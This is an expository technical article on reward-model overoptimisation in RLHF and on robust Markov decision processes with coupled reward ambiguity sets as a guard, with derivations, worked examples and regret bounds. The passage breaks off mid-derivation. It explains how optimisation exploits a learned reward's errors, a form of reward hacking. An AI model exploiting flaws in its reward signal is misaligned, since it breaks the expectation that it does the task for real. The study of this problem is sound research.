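# Robust Markov decision processes as a guard against reward-model overoptimisation

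## Learned rewards, overoptimisation and Markov decision processes

Reward-model overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising a machine-learning system's score on a learned measure of quality while its actual quality falls. It arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that people prefer to use. Robust Markov decision processes are one guard against overoptimisation. They are mathematical models of decision-making for a planner who knows part of the problem only approximately; in RLHF, that part is the reward. The planner defines a set of possibilities, called an ambiguity set, and chooses the course of action with the best worst-case result across that set.

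### From comparisons to a trained policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, it gives the probability of each response to each prompt. Preference-based training starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model already trained on written demonstrations to follow instructions. The reference policy produces two responses to each of many prompts, and a person marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving every response a numerical score. Developers then adjust the policy so that its responses score highly. They use a reward model because optimisation samples far more responses than people could judge as it runs, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

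The true reward $r^*(x,y)$ measures how good response $y$ to prompt $x$ is by the standard the developers care about, and nobody observes it directly. The learned reward $\hat r(x,y)$ is the reward model's estimate of the true reward.

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

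$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\{-[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]\}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula allows for disagreement, which is necessary because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss $-\log \Pr(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over the data. The formula is also used for data other than text. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, applies it to pairs of driving trajectories by adding up the rewards of each trajectory's steps.

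Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding any constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ leaves every predicted choice the same, so comparisons cannot reveal $c(x)$, however many are collected. The constant does not affect the ranking of policies, because it changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. But scores have no natural zero, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another. Two reward models can also differ by a constant everywhere and still predict the same choices in every comparison.

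In the last stage the policy maximises the learned reward less a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts, $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities,

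$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The objective's well-known solution is $\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point. The exponential amplifies errors in $\hat r$. With $\beta=0.1$, scoring a response 0.5 too high multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by $e^5$, about 150.

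A second measure of departure, the chi-square divergence, matters for the penalties that robust methods produce:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The chi-square divergence grows much faster than KL when training favours responses that are rare under the reference policy. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 0.001 to 0.1 and scales down the rest in proportion. The KL divergence is then 0.37 and the chi-square divergence is 9.8. If the response had started at 0.0001 instead, KL would be 0.60 and chi-square about 100.

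### Learned reward against gold reward

Measuring overoptimisation directly would take many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimised policies against each. Because the gold model could score any response without human judgement, they could track both its score and the smaller model's throughout optimisation.

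They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward; its KL divergence from the initial policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so it needs no training at all. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the policy itself in small steps. Under both, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the learned reward went on rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, two curves fit the gold reward well:

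$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

In these curves $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight above. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose its form from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then checked it on runs with $n$ up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Policy size mattered little, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

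Gao and colleagues found that varying the KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. The penalty stopped the policy sooner on the same path, much as ending the run early would have done. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues repeated the design with openly available models and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. They could eliminate overoptimisation of a single reward model with the penalty alone, but the weight they needed substantially lowered the gold reward. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves without accounting for whether the reward model is reliable in that direction.

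The gold model is itself a reward model, so it may make some of the same errors as the smaller ones, in which case the measured gap would be too small. The set-up also leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what they want.

In 2022 it was unclear how much extra data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ could reach on 128 new prompts. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. As $M$ increases from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits hardly better than $\log M$ ($R^2$ of 0.992 against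 0.990), so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fits badly.

Their theory gives a reason. If rewards are spread normally across responses with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy within a KL budget $K$ can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Comparisons carry information only about the responses that appear in them, and picking the best of a larger pool of normal draws brings quickly diminishing returns. A KL budget much beyond $\log(pM)$ buys nothing and exposes the policy to the errors of $\hat r$. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so they do not test the law under full policy training.

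According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, developers in 2026 often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent tasks whose results a program can check. Frontier training still involves human preferences, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers. That entry does not specify whether the workers' choices train the model directly or through a learned reward.

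The gold score can also rise and then fall when rewards come from grading rubrics instead of being learned from comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run with rubric rewards in which the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

If a reward model scores 100 responses of equal quality with independent, normally distributed errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its scores are right on average. The highest score, however, will exceed the true quality by about 2.5 on average, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive errors.

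When the responses differ in quality as well, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Gao and colleagues give the formula. If the true reward $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normal, both with mean 0, then a response with score $\hat x$ has an expected true reward of

$$\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of a high score is noise on average. The true reward still rises with the score, but more slowly than the score does. This kind of noise explains why the learned reward overestimates the gold reward, but not why the gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model failing outside its training data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where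 it helps.

A small change to the example is enough to produce the whole curve. Let 99% of responses be of a familiar kind, with true rewards that are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the reward model score these perfectly. The other 1% are of an odd kind that the comparisons hardly covered. Their true reward is always −1, and the reward model's errors on them have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Best-of-$n$ then gives these averages:

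| Responses drawn ($n$) | Learned reward of the winner | True reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 6.5 | −1.0 |

The reward model is unbiased on both kinds of response and makes no errors on 99% of them. With few draws, an odd response with a large enough error to win rarely appears. With 10,000 draws, about a hundred responses are odd, and the highest-scoring of them almost always beats every good answer, so the selection returns a bad response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says that optimisation "queries" a reward model where the preference data barely constrain it.

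Optimising an inaccurate learned reward does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that equals the true one plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so using it for best-of-$n$ does no damage. Errors do damage when they lift some responses to a prompt above better ones, because optimisation then favours the overrated responses. How far the errors distort the score of a whole policy depends on how often the policy produces each output.

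### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of choice over time. It consists of

- a set of states $s$ and a set of actions $a$,
- a distribution over starting states,
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the present state and action,
- a reward $r(s,a)$,
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which a reward loses value for every step of delay.

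A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ then has the expected reward

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Some authors multiply it by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to one. Grouping the terms of $J_r(\pi)$ by state-action pair instead of by time step turns the expected reward into a weighted sum,

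$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\langle d_\pi, r\rangle .$$

The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward. For a fixed policy, then, expected reward is linear in the reward: double the reward and the expectation doubles, add two rewards and the expectations add. It follows that the learned reward misjudges a policy by exactly

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_{r^*}(\pi)=\langle d_\pi,\;\hat r-r^*\rangle ,$$

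so an error at one state-action pair costs as much as the policy visits that pair.

In an example MDP with one state, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the occupancies sum to 10. The learned reward is 1 for the familiar action and 3 for the strange one; the true rewards are 1 and 0.5. A policy that takes the familiar action 80% of the time has occupancies 8 and 2, so its learned value is 14 and its true value is 9, an overstatement of 5. A policy that always takes the strange action has a learned value of 30 and a true value of 5. The reward error on the strange action is 2.5 in both cases, but the second policy takes that action five times as often, so its value is overstated by 25. Its learned value is more than twice the first policy's, although its true value is lower.

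With linearity, the true reward can also be defined when people disagree. If each user has their own reward function, averaging a policy's expected reward over users gives the same result as taking its expected reward under the mean of their reward functions. Wang and colleagues use this to define $r^*$ as the population mean.

### A language model as a decision process

There are two ways to fit a language model into this scheme. The simpler one has a single step, in which the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. The occupancy measure is then $d_\pi(x,y)=D(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt. Wang and colleagues choose this view because the reward model also scores complete responses. The drawback is that the number of actions, though finite for a fixed vocabulary and maximum length, is far too large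 to enumerate, so any method has to work from samples.

The other view treats each token as a step, where a token is the word or piece of a word that the model emits. The state is the prompt and all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives with the last token. The next state is the current state with the new token added to the end, so the transitions are deterministic and known, as Hahami and colleagues note.

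With $\gamma=1$, which is safe because responses have a maximum length, the two views give the same expected reward. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the last step of response $y$ to prompt $x$ has occupancy $D(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$. The KL penalty is also the same, because the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. In both views, only the reward has to be estimated. If a user or a software tool replies partway through, the probabilities of those replies must be estimated too, because the model's designers do not know them.

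## Robust Markov decision processes when only the reward is uncertain

Robust Markov decision processes were developed mainly for problems with a known reward and uncertain transition probabilities. In RLHF only the reward is uncertain, which removes several of the theory's difficulties, since most of them come from uncertain transitions.

### The max-min problem

A planner who estimates an MDP from data gets some of the numbers wrong, and the best policy for the estimated model may do badly in the real one. Robust planning replaces the single estimate with an ambiguity set $\mathcal U$ of possible pairs of transition probabilities $P$ and reward $r$. The planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value, which is its expected reward under the least favourable pair:

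$$\max_\pi\;\min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal U} J_{P,r}(\pi).$$

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a zero-sum game. The planner commits to a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the model that gives that policy the lowest value. The adversary is only a way to compute a value that the policy will at least reach, whichever model in the set is the true one.

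*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the study of robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The field became active after 2005, when Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and a paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui gave efficient solutions for one large class of ambiguity sets. Both papers dealt mainly with uncertain transitions, and *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) still describes robust reinforcement learning as planning with a fixed reward and an unknown transition model.

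### The robust Bellman operator

Planners usually solve an MDP by dynamic programming. The value $v(s)$ of a state is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards. The Bellman operator turns one guess at these values into a better one by adding the reward of the next step to the discounted guess for the state that follows. In the robust version, the adversary chooses the worst model at each state:

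$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal U}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Repeating this step always converges. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $\delta$ in any state. For fixed action probabilities and a fixed model, the two results differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, because the guess enters only as an average multiplied by $\gamma$. If every option's value changes by at most $\gamma\delta$, so do the minimum and maximum over those options. Each application therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most $\gamma$, and any starting guess leads to the same fixed point, where $v=Tv$. With $\gamma=0.9$, 22 applications cut the error at least tenfold.

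The recursion converges for every ambiguity set because the argument does not use the shape of $\mathcal U$, but whether it converges to the right answer depends on that shape.

### Rectangular and coupled sets

An ambiguity set is state-action-rectangular if the adversary can choose the model for each state-action pair separately, which makes the set a Cartesian product, $\mathcal U=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal U_{s,a}$. For rewards, the simplest case is a separate interval around each estimate. A state-rectangular set is a product over states only, $\mathcal U=\prod_s\mathcal U_s$, so a constraint may link the errors of different actions in the same state but not errors in different states. A coupled set has constraints that link errors across states, such as a cap on the total error.

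A set is state-rectangular exactly when combining some states' entries from one member with the remaining states' entries from any other member always gives a member of the set. With two states and one action each, a square of possible reward errors is state-rectangular, but a disc is not, because it lacks the corners where both errors are extreme.

Rectangularity makes the recursion correct because the adversary's worst choice in one state never restricts its choice in another, so the worst choices for all states together form one model in the set. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, proved this for state-action-rectangular sets, for which some deterministic policy is always optimal. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) extended the result to convex state-rectangular sets, for which the best policy may need to choose its actions at random.

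Wiesemann and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard. A proof by Grand-Clément shows how coupling makes the problem hard. It uses $n$ cities joined by one-way roads and a traveller who has no decisions to make. The traveller starts at home and earns a reward of 1 on each day spent there. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each city must sum to one, and the only coupling constraint is that the probabilities of the roads into each city must also sum to one.

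The adversary wants to keep the traveller away from home, but the constraint limits the average time between visits to $n$ days. The traveller's expected reward reaches its lower bound, $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, only if the roads allow a round trip through every city exactly once. Computing the worst-case value would therefore determine whether such a trip exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem. Without the constraint on incoming roads, the adversary could treat each city separately, and dynamic programming would find the worst-case value quickly.

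Finding the best robust policy can also be hard for much simpler coupled uncertainty sets. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) let the parameters of at most $D$ states depart from their estimates, with each state's parameters moving along a line segment. The problem is NP-hard if transition probabilities can change, but solvable in polynomial time if only rewards can.

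### What known transitions make easier

The difference comes from linearity. A policy's expected reward is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, because a change to one transition alters how often the policy visits every state that can follow. When the transitions are known, the occupancy measure $d_\pi$ is fixed for each policy, and the worst-case value over a set $\mathcal R$ of rewards is

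$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle d_\pi,r\rangle .$$

Minimising a linear function over a ball or a polytope is routine, whether or not the set is coupled.

*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves two further results for when $\mathcal R$ is convex (it contains every average of its members) and compact (it is bounded and includes its boundary). The first is that the planner need only consider stationary policies, which choose actions by the current state alone. For every history-dependent policy, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, so the two have the same expected reward under every $r$ in $\mathcal R$ and hence the same worst-case value. This argument fails when transitions are uncertain, because the occupancy measure then changes with the adversary's choice, and a planner can gain by inferring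 that choice from the states it reaches.

The other result is that the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle d_\pi,r\rangle=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\max_\pi\langle d_\pi,r\rangle .$$

The expression is linear in both $d_\pi$ and $r$, which range over convex compact sets, so the classical minimax theorem applies. The optimal value is therefore the same whether the policy or the reward is chosen first. The theorem also implies that the reward set contains a single pessimistic reward under which the robust policy is optimal in the ordinary sense.

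An example from Grand-Clément shows why convexity matters. There is one state with two actions, and either the first has reward 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that always takes the same action has a worst-case value of 0, while an even mix of the two has a worst-case value of 5. If the adversary had to commit first, the planner would always pick the action with reward 1 and get a value of 10. Swapping the maximum over policies with the minimum over rewards therefore changes the value for this set of two rewards, which is not convex.

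The set becomes convex if we add the averages, so that the actions have rewards $t$ and $1-t$ for any $t$ between 0 and 1. The value is then 5 whether the policy or the reward is chosen first. Each policy's worst-case value is unchanged, because its value is linear in $t$ and so is lowest at $t=0$ or $t=1$. Every policy is optimal under the pessimistic reward, $t=\tfrac12$, but only the even mix is robust, so planning against that reward alone would not be enough to find the robust policy.

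With the original two rewards, a planner that could see the rewards it received would learn which of the two was true after one step and earn 9.5. In RLHF, the policy can't do this because nobody observes the true reward.

Language-model training is the easy case because its transitions are known. Gadot and colleagues mention learning from human feedback as a setting where a precise reward is hard to obtain. Coupled sets also naturally describe a reward model's errors, because one network scores every response and a change in its parameters moves many scores together. It also helps that a language model can compute the probability of any response it produces, whereas a robot's designers have to estimate how often the robot visits each state.

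The advantage shrinks when replies from users or software tools make the transitions uncertain too. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a single policy may be NP-hard, even for a convex state-rectangular uncertainty set, if rewards and transitions are both uncertain and the reward can depend on the next state.

### Bellman recursion on a coupled set

The usual recursion may not work even when the problem is easy in principle. The following case adapts another of Grand-Clément's examples. Prompts A and B are equally common, and the rewards depend on one unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1. The best response to A is worth $1-t$. Prompt B has a cautious response worth 0 and a bold one worth $2t-1$.

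If B were the only prompt, the robust policy would always be cautious, because the bold response might be worth −1. With both prompts, the bold response is worth most exactly when the response to A is worth least. A policy that is bold on half of the B prompts earns

$$\tfrac12(1-t)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2t-1)=\tfrac14$$

on average, whatever $t$ is. A policy that is always cautious earns $\tfrac12(1-t)$, which falls to 0 at $t=1$. With a coupled set, then, the best way to answer one prompt can depend on which other prompts the policy faces.

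The robust Bellman operator does not find this hedge because it minimises over $t$ separately at each state. It uses $t=1$ at A and $t=0$ at B, although $t$ cannot take both values at once, and so it returns the always-cautious policy with a value of 0.

Gadot and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that, on a coupled set $\mathcal R$, the recursion converges to the worst-case value for $C(\mathcal R)$, the smallest state-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal R$. This is because the operator at state $s$ uses only the slice $\mathcal R_s=\{r(s,\cdot): r\in\mathcal R\}$, the rewards available in that state. The set $C(\mathcal R)$ is the product of these slices, so it has the same slices as $\mathcal R$. Both sets therefore give the same operator and fixed point.

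The iteration converges at its usual rate to the correct value for $C(\mathcal R)$ instead of $\mathcal R$, so nothing in the computation shows that the set has changed. Because $C(\mathcal R)$ contains $\mathcal R$, this value never overstates the worst case over $\mathcal R$, but the resulting policy is more cautious than the evidence requires. A method that lowers each response's score to its own worst case and then optimises the lowered scores makes the same substitution without any recursion. It solves the problem for a state-action-rectangular set, even if its designers intended a different one.

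For uncertain transitions, Grand-Clément shows that the recursion gives the correct value for every reward, discount factor and starting distribution only if the convex hull of the uncertainty set (the set plus all averages of its members) is state-rectangular.

When only the reward is uncertain, Gadot and colleagues find the worst reward for the policy as a whole, then run the ordinary Bellman recursion with that reward held fixed. If the uncertainty set is a ball around the learned reward, a formula gives the worst reward directly. This procedure evaluates a policy but does not improve it, because changing the policy in one state changes its occupancy measure and therefore the worst reward everywhere. To improve the policy, they compute its worst reward, change the policy slightly to increase its return under that reward, and repeat. For balls defined by an $L_p$ norm with $1<p<\infty$,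 they prove that after $k$ steps the gap to the best robust policy is at most a constant times $1/k$.

### What rectangularity costs

Consider 100 states with one action each, all visited equally often, and scale the occupancy measure to sum to one, so that every state has weight 0.01. Let the ambiguity set be an $L_2$ ball of radius $\alpha$ around the learned reward, so the squared errors across states sum to at most $\alpha^2$. The adversary does the most harm by lowering every reward equally. It can lower each by $\alpha/10$, since $100\times(\alpha/10)^2=\alpha^2$, so the worst-case loss is $\alpha/10$.

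The smallest rectangular set that contains the ball lets each reward fall by $\alpha$ regardless of the others, so the worst-case loss is $\alpha$. With 100 states, the error vector that produces this loss has length $10\alpha$, ten times the ball's radius. With $n$ equally visited states, the worst-case loss is $\alpha/\sqrt n$ for the ball and $\alpha$ for the rectangular set, so for 10,000 states they differ by a factor of 100.

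A planner could shrink the box until each reward can fall by only $\alpha/10$. The box would then give this policy the same loss as the ball does, but it would exclude errors that the ball allows, such as an error of $\alpha$ in a single state. For a policy that spends all its time in that state, the ball gives a loss of $\alpha$ and the shrunken box a loss of $\alpha/10$. A box with the same width everywhere deducts the same amount from every policy, so it never changes which policy is best, whereas the ball deducts more from a policy that concentrates its visits on a few states.

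### Separate choice is not statistical independence

Papers on rectangular sets often say that the adversary chooses errors "independently" across states. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, for example, introduces rectangularity as a structural independence assumption. The word describes which combinations of errors the adversary may choose, not how likely they are. If errors are statistically independent, every combination may be possible, but the errors are very unlikely to all take their worst values at once, which is a reason to use a coupled set.

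Mannor and colleagues make this argument precise. If the parameters of each state deviate from their estimates independently with probability $\alpha_s$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number of deviating states is no more than

$$\sum_s\alpha_s+\frac13\log\frac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\sum_s\alpha_s}{\log(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and 100 states that each deviate with probability 5%, the bound allows 13 deviating states. A rectangular set protects against all 100 deviating together, which has a probability of about $10^{-130}$.

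By the same reasoning, comparing the ball and the box at equal confidence is fairer than comparing them at equal radius. Suppose the reward errors in the 100 equally visited states are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each set is just large enough to contain the whole error vector 99% of the time. The ball then needs a radius of $11.7\sigma$, and its worst-case loss is $1.17\sigma$. The box has to extend $3.89\sigma$ in each direction, so its worst-case loss is $3.89\sigma$, more than three times the ball's.

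This advantage depends on the errors being independent. If one shared cause gives all 100 states the same error, both sets produce a loss of $2.58\sigma$, because the corner of the box, where every error is at its worst at once, is then a realistic case.

### Experiments with coupled reward sets

Gadot and colleagues compared the two kinds of set in small random MDPs with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. The planner was given the transitions and a nominal reward, the counterpart of the learned reward. At test time the true reward came from a normal distribution centred on the nominal one, with errors correlated across states and actions. One policy was robust to a state-rectangular set with an $L_2$ ball of radius $\alpha$ in each state, and the other to a single $L_2$ ball of radius $\alpha$ over all states and actions. They tested both policies on 1,000 sampled rewards and averaged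 the worst 5% of each policy's results.

The policy trained on the coupled set did better in that worst 5%, and its performance depended less on the choice of $\alpha$. It was less sensitive partly because the rectangular set is much larger at the same $\alpha$. The test also suited the coupled set, since the sampled rewards varied jointly around the nominal reward. The published settings list a single random seed.

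They then tried two simulated control tasks that are too large for exact calculation, using a second network to estimate how often the policy visited each state. In the first task a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and in the second a four-legged robot learns to walk forward. Each reward included a penalty that applied only within a certain range of the car's acceleration or the robot's sideways position. The limit of this range was 1 in training, but in testing it varied from 0 to 2 for the car and from 0 to 4 for the robot. The baselines were PPO and domain randomisation, which trains on many versions of the reward and so had access to changes like those in the test. Each method had ten runs per task.

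The robust method did better than both baselines when the range was far from its training value. It also did better than PPO under the unchanged training reward, where there was no change to guard against. Gadot and colleagues point to earlier findings that regularisation, an added penalty that discourages extreme solutions, can alone raise average performance. Regularisation may also explain some of the gain under changed rewards. They did not run a rectangular method on these two tasks, so only the small MDPs test coupling directly. In all the experiments the researchers wrote or sampled the rewards themselves, so none of them tests the errors a reward model makes after learning from human comparisons.

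## How planning for the worst case bounds the loss

A policy's regret is the gap between its expected reward and that of the best policy under the same reward function. If the true reward function lies in the ambiguity set, the robust policy's regret is at most twice the possible error in the learned value of the best policy. This bound does not depend on errors about any other policy. Ordinary optimisation lacks this protection because its regret also depends on the error for whichever policy it picks.

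### The regret bound

Take an ambiguity set $\mathcal R$ that is symmetric around the learned reward, so that whenever $\hat r+e$ is in the set, $\hat r-e$ is too. Let

$$w(\pi)=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_r(\pi)\big|$$

be the largest gap between the learned and the possible expected reward of policy $\pi$. By symmetry, some reward in the set puts the policy's value a full $w(\pi)$ below the learned one, so its worst-case value is $J_{\hat r}(\pi)-w(\pi)$. The robust policy $\pi_{\text{rob}}$ maximises this difference. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward. If $r^*$ is in $\mathcal R$, then

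$$\begin{aligned}
J_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{rob}}) &\ge J_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{rob}})-w(\pi_{\text{rob}})\\
&\ge J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)-w(\pi^*)\\
&\ge J_{r^*}(\pi^*)-2w(\pi^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the learned reward overstates the value of $\pi_{\text{rob}}$ by at most $w(\pi_{\text{rob}})$. The second holds because no policy has a higher worst-case value than $\pi_{\text{rob}}$. The third holds because the learned reward understates the value of $\pi^*$ by at most $w(\pi^*)$. The regret is therefore at most $2w(\pi^*)$.

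Ordinary optimisation picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest learned value, and the same steps give

$$\begin{aligned}
J_{r^*}(\hat\pi) &\ge J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)-w(\hat\pi)\\
&\ge J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)-w(\hat\pi)\\
&\ge J_{r^*}(\pi^*)-w(\pi^*)-w(\hat\pi).
\end{aligned}$$

The regret of $\hat\pi$ is at most $w(\pi^*)+w(\hat\pi)$. The second term can be large because optimisation favours policies whose value the learned reward overstates. The bound for $\pi_{\text{rob}}$ has no matching term $w(\pi_{\text{rob}})$ because the robust objective already subtracts it.

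The robust proof works for any policy $\pi$, not just the optimal $\pi^*$, so the robust policy's return under $r^*$ is at least $J_{r^*}(\pi)-2w(\pi)$ for every $\pi$. The proof also doesn't need symmetry. Without it, the regret is at most $J_{r^*}(\pi^*)-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}J_r(\pi^*)$, which is no more than the range of $J_r(\pi^*)$ over $r\in\mathcal R$.

### An example with two responses

Suppose response A scores 1.0, give or take 0.1, and response B scores 1.4, give or take 0.9. Ordinary optimisation picks B. The robust rule compares the worst cases, 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, and picks A.

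| True worth of B | Loss from picking B (ordinary) | Bound | Loss from picking A (robust) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

If B is worth 0.6, A is the best response. The reward model's score for A is nearly right, so the bound on the robust rule's loss is only 0.2, and it stays there however many poorly understood responses we add. Suppose a third response scores 5.0, give or take 4.5, but is truly worth 0.5. The robust rule still picks A, while ordinary optimisation picks the third response and the bound on its loss rises to 4.6.

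When B is worth 1.4, following the robust rule sacrifices 0.4 for safety. The bound of 1.8 is not very reassuring, because the reward model's estimate for the best response is uncertain.

If A and B are the only options, the robust choice, A, has the larger possible regret. Picking A gives a regret of 1.4 if B is worth 2.3 and A is worth 0.9, whereas the regret from picking B is never more than 0.6. Maximising the worst-case value secures the highest guaranteed reward, but it does not always minimise the largest possible regret, which is the objective Wang and colleagues prefer.

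### Why the comparison needs a reference policy

The example assumed that each score is accurate to within a known margin. Preference data cannot supply such margins because they leave the constant $c(x)$ for each prompt undetermined. Suppose the data show that one response is better than another by between 0.9 and 1.1. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit the data, and so do rewards of −999 and −1,000. Over all rewards that fit, every policy has a worst-case value of minus infinity, so the robust rule cannot rank the policies.

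The remedy is to subtract the expected reward of a fixed reference policy $\mu$ before taking the minimum:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)\big].$$

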